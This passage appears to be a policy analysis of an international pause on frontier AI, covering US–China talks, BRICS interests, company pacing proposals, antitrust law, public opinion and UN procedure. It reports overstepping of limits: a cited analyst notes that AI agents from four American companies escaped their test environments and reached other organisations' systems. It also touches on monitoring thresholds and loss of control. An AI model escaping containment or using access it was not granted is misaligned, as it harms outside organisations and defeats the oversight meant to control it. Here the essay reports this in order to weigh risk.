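The US rule on foreign data centres came on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. On 1 December the ministry's spokesman described the American rules on foreign compute and advanced semiconductors as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI (HK01 (2026)). Before the rule, the state newspaper China Daily had already complained that Washington was urging cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports.

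The chip controls make China more likely to see an American request for a pause as an attempt to hold it back. Amodei's essay asked for both a speed limit and continued restrictions on chips, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook". China has reason for concern. If a pause stopped training in both countries but kept the controls and did not limit the accumulation of chips, American companies could keep adding chips and would restart training with a larger advantage than they had before.

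The controls may also make Washington less interested in a deal. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. A government that expects its rival to fall further behind has less reason to give anything up for an agreement.

The United States could in principle offer to loosen its export controls in return for a pause, but China would then receive the hardware it would need for a breakout, the secret or open resumption of forbidden training. The more chips the United States offered, the faster China could resume. The exchange would make sense only if the United States could see where the chips were and how they were being used. The September talks avoided this issue by leaving out export controls.

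The controls do give Beijing a reason to keep talking. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted by NDTV, calls Trump "Xi's best option" because Chinese officials want to stop further restrictions and see him as friendlier than others in his administration. But the AI dialogue began as part of the trade talks, under Bessent, whose department helped draft the November rule. The dialogue is therefore probably vulnerable to trade disputes. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

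### Incident management or an opening?

Most of the analysts quoted on the talks expect the two governments to do little beyond managing incidents. Triolo told Forlini that an agreement is "a long way" off because the countries haven't settled basic matters such as which models to test and how. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the channel to cover accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve given their relationship. He thinks China is close enough to the leading American models to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

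Others see the same modest steps as a beginning. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, considered a formal agreement nearly impossible before the September summit but also unnecessary at this stage. She thought Trump and Xi could create political space for later work just by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin in November, proposed that the dialogue next address what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent has already put pre-release testing on the agenda, and common tests would start to provide the baseline that Triolo finds missing. They could also help define a condition for relaxing a pause.

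Events since May fit the narrower forecast better. In about six months, the two governments have gone from promising to talk to having a channel with no announced staff and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. Neither is a step towards limiting AI development. An agreed method for testing frontier models would be better evidence that they might agree to limits, because it would apply to models before the public can use them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia (2026).

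## What do BRICS members and other states outside the OECD want?

In their joint statements, governments outside the OECD ask mainly for access to AI and a say in its rules. A UN consultation in the first half of 2026 found a similar priority among governments in general. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consultation drew more than 1,500 written submissions and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Capacity-building is help with the infrastructure, skills and institutions needed to develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. A pause would improve safety but do nothing directly for capacity, so its advocates are offering most governments something other than their first priority.

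### What BRICS leaders have agreed

BRICS leaders adopted a statement on the global governance of AI in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. In it, they put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, warn that a proliferation of other initiatives could worsen inequalities, and ask for decisions by consensus. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025) describes the statement as the basis for a common stance in talks with the rich countries that lead AI development.

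The statement also affirms every country's right to write its own AI rules. This counts against a pause that the United States and China negotiate between themselves and then expect everyone else to observe. It still allows for a pause treaty, because a state exercises its sovereignty when it consents to one.

The leaders claim that all countries have a right to develop AI as well as use it. They want fewer financial barriers to research, more open-source development, and easier access to technology and "critical components", which presumably include chips. A treaty that gave the United States and China a higher limit than other countries would be incompatible with this right, but one that held every country to the same limit might be compatible.

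The part of the statement that comes closest to supporting a pause is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Its heading calls for a "prudent approach", but the text recommends only ethical research and responsible deployment, partly to speed up economic growth. The danger it describes is that a few actors might control AGI and make other countries dependent on them. The statement sets no limit on frontier development and applies only to non-military AI.

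The leaders met again in New Delhi in September 2026. Their declaration calls for wider access to AI resources, for safety and reliability, and for a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026). It also mentions AI under energy, finance, industry and intellectual property, according to The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026). None of the passages in these two reports limits frontier development. The declaration's central commitment on AI is to carry out the 2025 statement, according to Hindustan Times' *Brics leaders vow crackdown on ‘scam compounds’*. The leaders adopted the declaration on 12 September, the day Amodei published his call for a speed limit, so its omission of that proposal is not a rejection.

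BRICS members agree more easily on principles for AI than on security. In May 2026 their foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement because the war in Iran divided them, so India issued a chair's statement instead (*Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting*, 2026). A common BRICS position on a pause would be much harder to reach than the Rio statement was, because a pause would raise security questions, such as which foreign inspectors a member would admit.

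### China's plan and its new organisation

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, a few weeks after the Rio summit. The plan has 13 points, most of which concern spreading AI through digital infrastructure, shared data, common standards, open-source cooperation and help for developing countries. Its safety section proposes risk assessments, testing, different rules for different levels of risk, and sharing information about threats. None of the points requires a government to stop a training run. In July 2026 China's economic planning agency added a separate plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security governance.

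The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is China's attempt to build an institution around these aims. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organisation as outside the UN system and lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia among the founders. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian founders. These press accounts do not make clear whether South Africa, India, the UAE or Saudi Arabia are among them.

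The new body is somewhat at odds with the Rio statement, which warned against duplicating governance efforts. China responds that WAICO would be a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025).

Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that China kept the details of WAICO's charter secret when it proposed the organisation in 2025. Chinese officials said at the time that any willing government could join and that the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. Accounts of the 2026 signing give more detail about the organisation's purposes than about how members would vote. But China has stressed that members would be equal and that each could develop AI according to its own circumstances. A majority vote that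 stopped a dissenting member's training runs would contradict that promise, even if the voting rules allowed it.

Signing the agreement also doesn't mean that WAICO can already take decisions, because founding agreements of this kind normally take effect only after enough signatories have ratified them. Participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise considered WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said that few African countries took part, although ten of the 29 founders are African. Their point about commitments is stronger, since guidelines and technical help would not restrict any member's companies.

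The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, where the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica that month and WAICO in July. Joining both makes sense for a state that wants chips from the United States and cheap models from China. Neither grouping asks its members to slow AI development.

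### Seven governments and what they have at stake

**India** has chosen to regulate lightly. Its government's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 list "innovation over restraint" as a principle. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries, including the United States and China, supported the summit's final declaration, which contained no concrete commitments. India joined Pax Silica the same month. It also keeps some distance from Chinese-led efforts on AI. India belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian group, but is not among the states listed in the AI declaration by the group's leaders, which is reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

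At the 2026 BRICS summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that developing countries must turn from "rule-taker" to "rule-shaper", as allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) reports. He was talking about world governance generally, but the remark suggests that India would not welcome a treaty the US and China had already settled between themselves. India has the engineers to build frontier models eventually, so it could lose more from a long pause than most other states.

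**Russia** has come closer than the others to rejecting a pause. In November 2023 Vladimir Putin told an AI conference in Moscow that a ban was impossible, because the technology would develop elsewhere and Russia would fall behind. This is an objection to stopping alone, so a pause that reliably bound the United States and China would answer much of it. Russia might gain from such a pause, since it has poor access to advanced chips and little prospect of overtaking either country soon. It is also a founding member of WAICO, and its veto in the Security Council gives it more influence over a UN decision than its AI industry would.

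**Brazil** supports regulating AI and also demands access to it. In December 2024 its Senate passed a bill that would ban some uses of AI and place stricter duties on high-risk systems. The bill would limit uses of AI rather than its development. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the Rio summit that AI must not be "a privilege for the few" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). Brazil helped found WAICO but has also been in accession talks with the OECD since 2022, so it may not stay outside both Western and Chinese arrangements. The November 2026 US rule tightens chip controls for Brazil and other countries, so Brazil has a practical reason to care how a pause would treat hardware.

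**South Africa** presents AI as a development issue for the whole continent. Its 2024 policy framework emphasises skills, infrastructure and ethical use, and it used its G20 presidency in 2025 to promote an AI for Africa initiative. It has no frontier developer that a pause would restrain. Its concerns are whether a pause would come with access to computing and whether African states would have a say in ending it.

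The **UAE** has already invested heavily in AI. It is building a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies, planned to reach five gigawatts, and it joined Pax Silica in January 2026. As a BRICS member it has endorsed self-reliance in digital technology, yet its plans depend on American chips. A pause on training would remove one of the main reasons to build at that scale, though the campus would still be useful because companies would need chips to run existing models.

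**Saudi Arabia** has made a similar bet through HUMAIN and signed a strategic AI partnership with the United States in November 2025. Saudi Arabia's BRICS membership is doubtful, so the group's texts are weak evidence of what the country wants. Agreement between Washington and Beijing would probably matter more to both Gulf states than any BRICS text, because Washington can withhold chips from them.

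**Indonesia** joined BRICS in 2025, helped found WAICO and, like Brazil, is negotiating to join the OECD. Under its national AI strategy, which runs to 2045, it plans to use AI in health, food security, education and public administration. None of these uses requires Indonesia to build its own frontier model. But foreign companies want to build data centres in Southeast Asia, and the new US chip rule covers Indonesia too. Indonesia would lose some of that business if a pause banned Chinese companies from training there.

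### Calls for binding limits, and public opinion

The Holy See, which is outside the OECD, published a message in December 2023 in which Pope Francis urged states to adopt a binding treaty regulating both the development and the use of AI. He did not call for a halt or specify a compute threshold, though a pause would be compatible with his appeal. Pakistan has called for a binding ban on autonomous weapons since 2013, but that would limit one use of AI without restricting civilian training.

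Surveys suggest that people in some of these countries are more hopeful about AI than people in the West. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reports an Ipsos survey in which 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 39% in the United States. The true difference may be smaller, because Ipsos's online samples in less wealthy countries tend to be more urban and educated than the general population. The question also did not mention a pause, and someone who likes today's AI products could support a halt to more powerful ones or fear losing the next improvement.

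### Would a pause freeze an unequal order?

If every country stopped training larger models tomorrow, American and Chinese companies would keep their models, their customers and most of the world's chips. States that have not built frontier AI would give up the chance to do so. The UN's scientific panel on AI highlighted this concentration in its 2026 report, and the BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) complains that the concentration is deepening the digital divide. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason: the treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons but denied them to others.

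How much a state would give up depends on how long the pause lasts. India, Brazil or Indonesia would lose almost nothing in a six-month pause, because none of them could reach the frontier in that time. They would give up more in an open-ended pause, especially if only the leading AI states decide when the risk has fallen enough to end it.

The level of the limit matters at least as much. Falcon-180B, which an Abu Dhabi institute released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text). At roughly six operations per parameter for each token, training it took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, nearly four times what MIRI's draft treaty would allow. The objection is largely right under a limit that low, because the UAE would have to promise not to repeat something it did three years ago, while American companies kept models that took over a hundred times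 as much compute.

A limit at the frontier could instead reduce inequality. If no one could train a model with more than the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP used for Grok 4, the leaders could not use larger runs to pull further ahead, and the UAE or India could spend years catching up. But this would be less safe, because more states would come within reach of a breakout, and better methods would let them do more with the permitted compute. MIRI's low limit avoids that danger, but it is much harder to persuade states that are behind to accept it.

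The objection also assumes that these states could catch up if development continued, which is doubtful for most of them. The American share of new compute has been growing. The Rio statement itself warns that concentrated AGI could worsen inequality, and an unrestricted race between American and Chinese companies might do that. In a pause, a state like South Africa would mainly lose a theoretical chance of reaching the frontier. India and the Gulf states would lose a more realistic chance, because they have the people or the money to compete later.

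Defenders of a pause reply that states outside the frontier also bear the risk, which is true of any accident that crosses borders. Bharath Reddy, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution in India, notes in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* that agents from four American companies have recently escaped their test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems. Such an incident could harm a hospital in Jakarta even if Indonesia had never trained a large model. This risk gives Indonesia a reason to want the United States and China to stop, and to want a say in the decision, but little reason to accept a low limit of its own unless its refusal would cause the two countries to resume.

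Another reply is that existing systems would stay available, so poorer countries could keep using AI in schools and clinics. This is mostly right for models with published weights. Adapting a 40-billion-parameter model to a local language with 100 billion tokens of text would take about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, which even MIRI's draft would permit. Access to closed models is less secure. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Reddy adds that Chinese officials have discussed restricting overseas access to their most advanced models. For this reply to work, a treaty would have to guarantee access explicitly, and officials in both Washington and Beijing would resist a guarantee that covered dangerous cyber capabilities.

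The leaders could also offer to share the benefits of AI in return for a state's consent. That would address the BRICS demand more directly than the other replies, but BRICS leaders asked for the ability to develop AI as well as its products. Subsidised use of an American model would meet only part of that demand and could deepen the dependence that the Rio statement warns about. Supplying chips would meet more of it, but a state could also use the chips to break the pause.

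## What say should companies, scientists and the public have?

Governments would sign a pause agreement, but they don't own the AI systems it would cover, and they know less about those systems than the people who build them. Companies and scientists therefore have some claim to take part in the decision. The public has a different claim, because everyone would live with the consequences of pausing or continuing.

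### What the companies have asked for

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, so that society would have the option of buying time. They did not ask for a pause. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped people with different views on slowing down sign the same text.

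The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A copy of the list with 1,134 signatories shows that 1,116 worked for four American companies: 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The letter is good evidence of worry inside those companies, but we can learn little from it about opinion in Chinese companies.

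In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposing three steps that companies and governments need not take in order. First, each frontier company would give outside experts, called *embedded evaluators*, the same kind of continuing access as employees so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as their compliance can be checked. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

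Embedded evaluators are modelled on bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic already publishes risk reports that run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete. An evaluator inside the company could notice what a report omits. The newsletter writer thezvi says that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access the companies promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

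### How pacing differs from a pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks Congress for a law that would slow development. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. Unlike a pause, which stops everyone regardless of their safeguards, his law would let a company continue as soon as its safeguards were good enough.

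According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the law Amodei proposes would let the authorities block the training of a model that fell short of the safety standard for its abilities. If no company could meet the standard, frontier training would pause throughout the United States, with no fixed end.

His law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement, and to give researchers time to study each new model. The responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research.

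The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from dangerous capability levels. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, within the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. But the real delay could be much shorter, because human researchers and older models could keep working on the next generation during each wait.

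Anthropic has also postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January, though smaller experiments continue. It wants to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if necessary. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

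Amodei opposes a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. His first objection is to a pause without China, and it would largely disappear if China joined and other states could check that it complied. Thezvi wants Amodei to state whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. His other two reasons suggest that he might not, in which case a treaty with China would not win his support.

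### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI argues that people could lose control of even a system that behaves as intended if they no longer understood it. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable.

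Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first would concern whether they can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds using *perplexity* alongside other tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4.

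A developer can measure perplexity throughout a training run and stop before crossing a line, which is an advantage over the forbidden abilities in the 2025 superintelligence statement. Perplexity also reflects improvements in data and algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. But the score depends on the test text, and a developer that obtained the text could train on it. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking or research while barely changing how well it predicts ordinary text. OpenAI would therefore need the other tests, which are harder to agree on.

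OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cites this disadvantage as a reason for common standards, under which a careful developer would not lose ground. OpenAI's proposal doesn't name a regulator or give a number for the first threshold.

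### Why the companies can't simply agree among themselves

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American developers increasingly agree that they may need to slow down but that none can risk doing so alone. An agreement among the companies could address this, but it would be risky under American law. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

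Antitrust law is the main obstacle to a pause agreed among companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to delay their products looks much like an agreement to limit output. A safety motive might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

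Each company may still delay its own models, and companies may lobby together for a law. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, or impose the same limit on all companies, which would then be obeying a rule rather than making a private deal.

The federal government's main effort so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It does not oblige the companies to slow down, though it could help outsiders learn what they are doing.

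### Would the companies write rules that favour themselves?

Critics say the established companies want to keep competitors out of the market. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposal, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that these companies can afford many lawyers and would end up writing the rules. In September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the laboratories to police themselves without a cartel. Others point out that Anthropic published its essay 11 days after selling shares to the public, and that its prospectus had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month.

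The charge is stronger against some of the rules than others. Amodei's law would exempt small start-ups because it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a company that can pay for a frontier training run can afford a few evaluators. The waiting period would mostly burden whichever company leads, since a follower whose model did not advance the frontier might not have to wait. It would therefore help Anthropic if Google led and hurt Anthropic if Anthropic led. Developers that publish their weights have more reason to worry, because they can't withdraw a model after an evaluator finds a problem. A strict standard could push them out of the frontier market and leave it to companies that sell access to closed models.

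Amodei replies partly through the other terms he asks for. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they obeyed the rules. An industry that wanted regulation to shield it would ask for the opposite. He also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. OpenAI asks for mandatory national regulation.

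These are good reasons to doubt that the proposals are only a commercial manoeuvre. But both companies would let frontier development continue under conditions they helped to define, and both could lose a lot from a general halt. Quartz described Amodei as wanting to "both sell the engine and mind the speed limit". Governments need the companies' evidence on what is technically feasible, and the companies would have to carry out any pause. Neither fact entitles them to a vote on whether to pause, and their financial interest is a strong reason to deny them one.

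### What scientists can and can't settle

Scientists can estimate how likely a catastrophe is and whether a delay would help to prevent it, but so far they disagree widely. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey took place in 2023, so it does not reflect what researchers have since learned from much more capable models.

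Better evidence could narrow this disagreement, but companies hold much of it. According to Freedom Bunker, the independent evaluator METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and estimated that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Outside scientists can't fully test such an estimate, and company scientists have jobs and shares that depend on the answer.

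Even agreement on the risk would not settle whether to pause. Suppose every expert agreed that a two-year pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 3%. A patient whose disease AI might cure within those two years could oppose the pause, and a healthy parent of young children could support it, while both accepted the numbers. They disagree about how much risk to accept and for what benefit, and expertise in machine learning doesn't make anyone's answer more correct.

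Experts often combine scientific judgements with judgements about acceptable risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The state of alignment research is a scientific matter, but how good it must be before scaling counts as responsible is partly a choice about risk. Pachocki would not leave that choice to companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he wants mandatory safety standards, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

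The October 2025 superintelligence statement makes scientific consensus and public support separate conditions for lifting its prohibition. Scientists could therefore keep the prohibition in place, but could not end it by themselves. Requiring consensus also puts the burden of proof on developers, because continued disagreement among scientists would prolong the prohibition. The statement does not specify how to measure public support, or in which countries.

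### What the public thinks about slowing down

In polls, Americans tend to favour slower AI development. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults about a pause on certain kinds of AI research, and found 51% in favour and 25% opposed. YouGov polls that year found 58% to 61% in favour. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference.

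Gallup worded the choice differently in a spring 2025 survey of 3,128 US adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. It asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. 80% chose the first option and 9% the second. That autumn the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults, and 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for such a prohibition, so its result deserves a little more caution than Gallup's.

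None of these results shows how many Americans would support a pause that China refused to join, or one that delayed a medical treatment they needed. They also don't cover opinion in China or India, and the Ipsos survey that included China had no question about a pause. A government that claimed a worldwide public mandate for a pause would go well beyond the evidence.

### Should everyone affected have a say?

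In political theory, the *all-affected principle* holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Robert Dahl gave it a well-known modern form in *After the Revolution?* (1970). Applied to frontier AI, the principle gives a say to people far beyond the United States and China, since a system that escaped control could harm people anywhere. It also gives a say to people whom a pause would harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a long pause could put other families in the same position.

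Robert Goodin points out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that who is affected depends on what is decided, so nobody can list the people affected before the decision. He concludes that the principle should include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in practice means giving nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. A narrower alternative gives a say only to people who must obey the resulting rules. For a pause, these would be the people of the states that joined, and a country with no AI industry could still be left out of a decision that its safety depended on.

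People can have a say without a vote, through their own governments, public consultations, or a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence and make recommendations. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens to consider its abortion law before a referendum in 2018. The companies endorse at least the general idea of a public say. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that AGI must be "democratically governed" and that people everywhere need a meaningful voice. Altman wrote in November that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

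One practical objection to giving the public a say is that some of the evidence must stay secret because it would help attackers or thieves. This limits who can inspect the evidence, but people can decide how much risk they accept without seeing the details of a cyberattack. They would have to trust evaluators or elected representatives who had seen those details.

Speed is a harder problem, because a year-long consultation could end after several new generations of models have been released. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Legislatures could avoid some of this delay by debating the conditions for a pause in advance and letting officials apply them. A pause would also give the public more time to deliberate, which Amodei counts among the benefits of pacing.

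The last objection is that most people don't understand the technology. That is a good reason to let experts estimate the risk, but a weak one for excluding the public from deciding how much of it to accept, because engineers and executives have no special knowledge of what other people value.

### Who can bind a state at home?

A pause could bind a state only after the right officials consented to it. A US president who wanted to join could choose among several procedures, and the choice would affect how quickly the country could join and how long its commitment would last.

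Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. The president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement as ordinary legislation. This takes a majority in each house, though most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. *Sole executive agreements*, which rest on the president's own constitutional powers, don't need a vote in Congress. They are the fastest to make, but a later president can easily abandon them.

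China would have reason to fear that a pause Trump accepted on his own authority might not outlast his term, which ends in January 2029. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement by executive action in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Senate approval would offer only limited reassurance, since presidents have withdrawn from approved treaties without asking the Senate again, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

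A US president might not be free to agree to a pause alone. A 1961 arms control law bars the government from committing to militarily significant limits on American armaments except by treaty or legislation. Whether frontier AI counts as an armament is unsettled, but opponents of a pause would surely argue that it does.

Signing an agreement also wouldn't by itself give the government power to stop a company from training a model. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties can't be enforced in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, and that the president can't make them enforceable alone. The government already has some power over AI companies. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. But those controls concerned access to finished models, while a pause would have to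 cover training inside a laboratory.

Congress could give the authorities power to block training before any treaty existed. Amodei opposes a pause, but the law he proposes would grant that power. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a more drastic bill, which would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Either law would remain in force until Congress repealed it or a court struck it down, so it could reassure a foreign government more than a president's signature would.

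Other states divide this authority differently. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties. The Communist Party controls the legislature, so the committee is very unlikely to reject a treaty openly. India's government can conclude a treaty without a parliamentary vote, but Parliament must pass a law before the treaty can restrict what private companies do.

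## Which body would start and end a pause, and by what rule?

A pause needs a body that can start it and later raise or lift the limits. That body should include the states whose refusal would defeat the pause, and its decisions should bind them. As few other states as possible should have the power to block its decisions. No existing body meets all these requirements.

### What the United Nations could do

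In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote and none has a veto. Under the UN Charter, a recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members voting for or against, so 129 votes would be enough if every member voted. The Assembly could call for a pause even if the United States and China objected, but neither would have to comply, because the Assembly can only recommend such measures. A large majority would still put pressure on governments, and the 1991 moratorium on large-scale driftnet fishing was based mainly on an Assembly resolution. But the votes might be hard to win, because governments ranked capacity-building above safety in the UN's consultation.

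The Security Council can bind every UN member if nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members vetoes. The Council has made general rules before. Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires every government to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council could likewise order every government to forbid AI training runs above a set size. India, Brazil and the Emirates would have to comply even if they had opposed the order.

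The American and Chinese vetoes in the UN Security Council do little harm, because a pause that either country rejected would fail anyway. The Russian, French and British vetoes are more of a problem. None of these three countries could soon surpass the AI frontier on its own, but any of them could block a pause or demand something in return, such as relief from sanctions for Russia. A permanent member can also abstain, which does not count as a veto, so China could let a pause through without publicly supporting it.

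Once a pause is in force, the effect of the veto depends on whether the resolution has an end date. If it had none, the Council would need a new resolution to lift the pause, and any permanent member could keep the pause in place by vetoing that resolution. Lawyers call this a *reverse veto*. If the resolution expired after a year, the Council would have to vote to renew it, and any permanent member could end the pause by vetoing the renewal.

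### The Global Dialogue and its Scientific Panel

The General Assembly has also created a forum specifically for AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first session was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international AI forum in which all UN members took part alongside companies, researchers and civil society.

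The session produced speeches, proposals and a scientific report, but apparently no commitment to limit AI development. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global system of governance, proposed a pledge on child safety and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several experts saw the session as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, but others found it abstract.

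The Dialogue is poorly suited to deciding on a pause. Its next session is in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first, and frontier companies can release several new models in that time. Its current mandate doesn't cover any sessions after May 2027.

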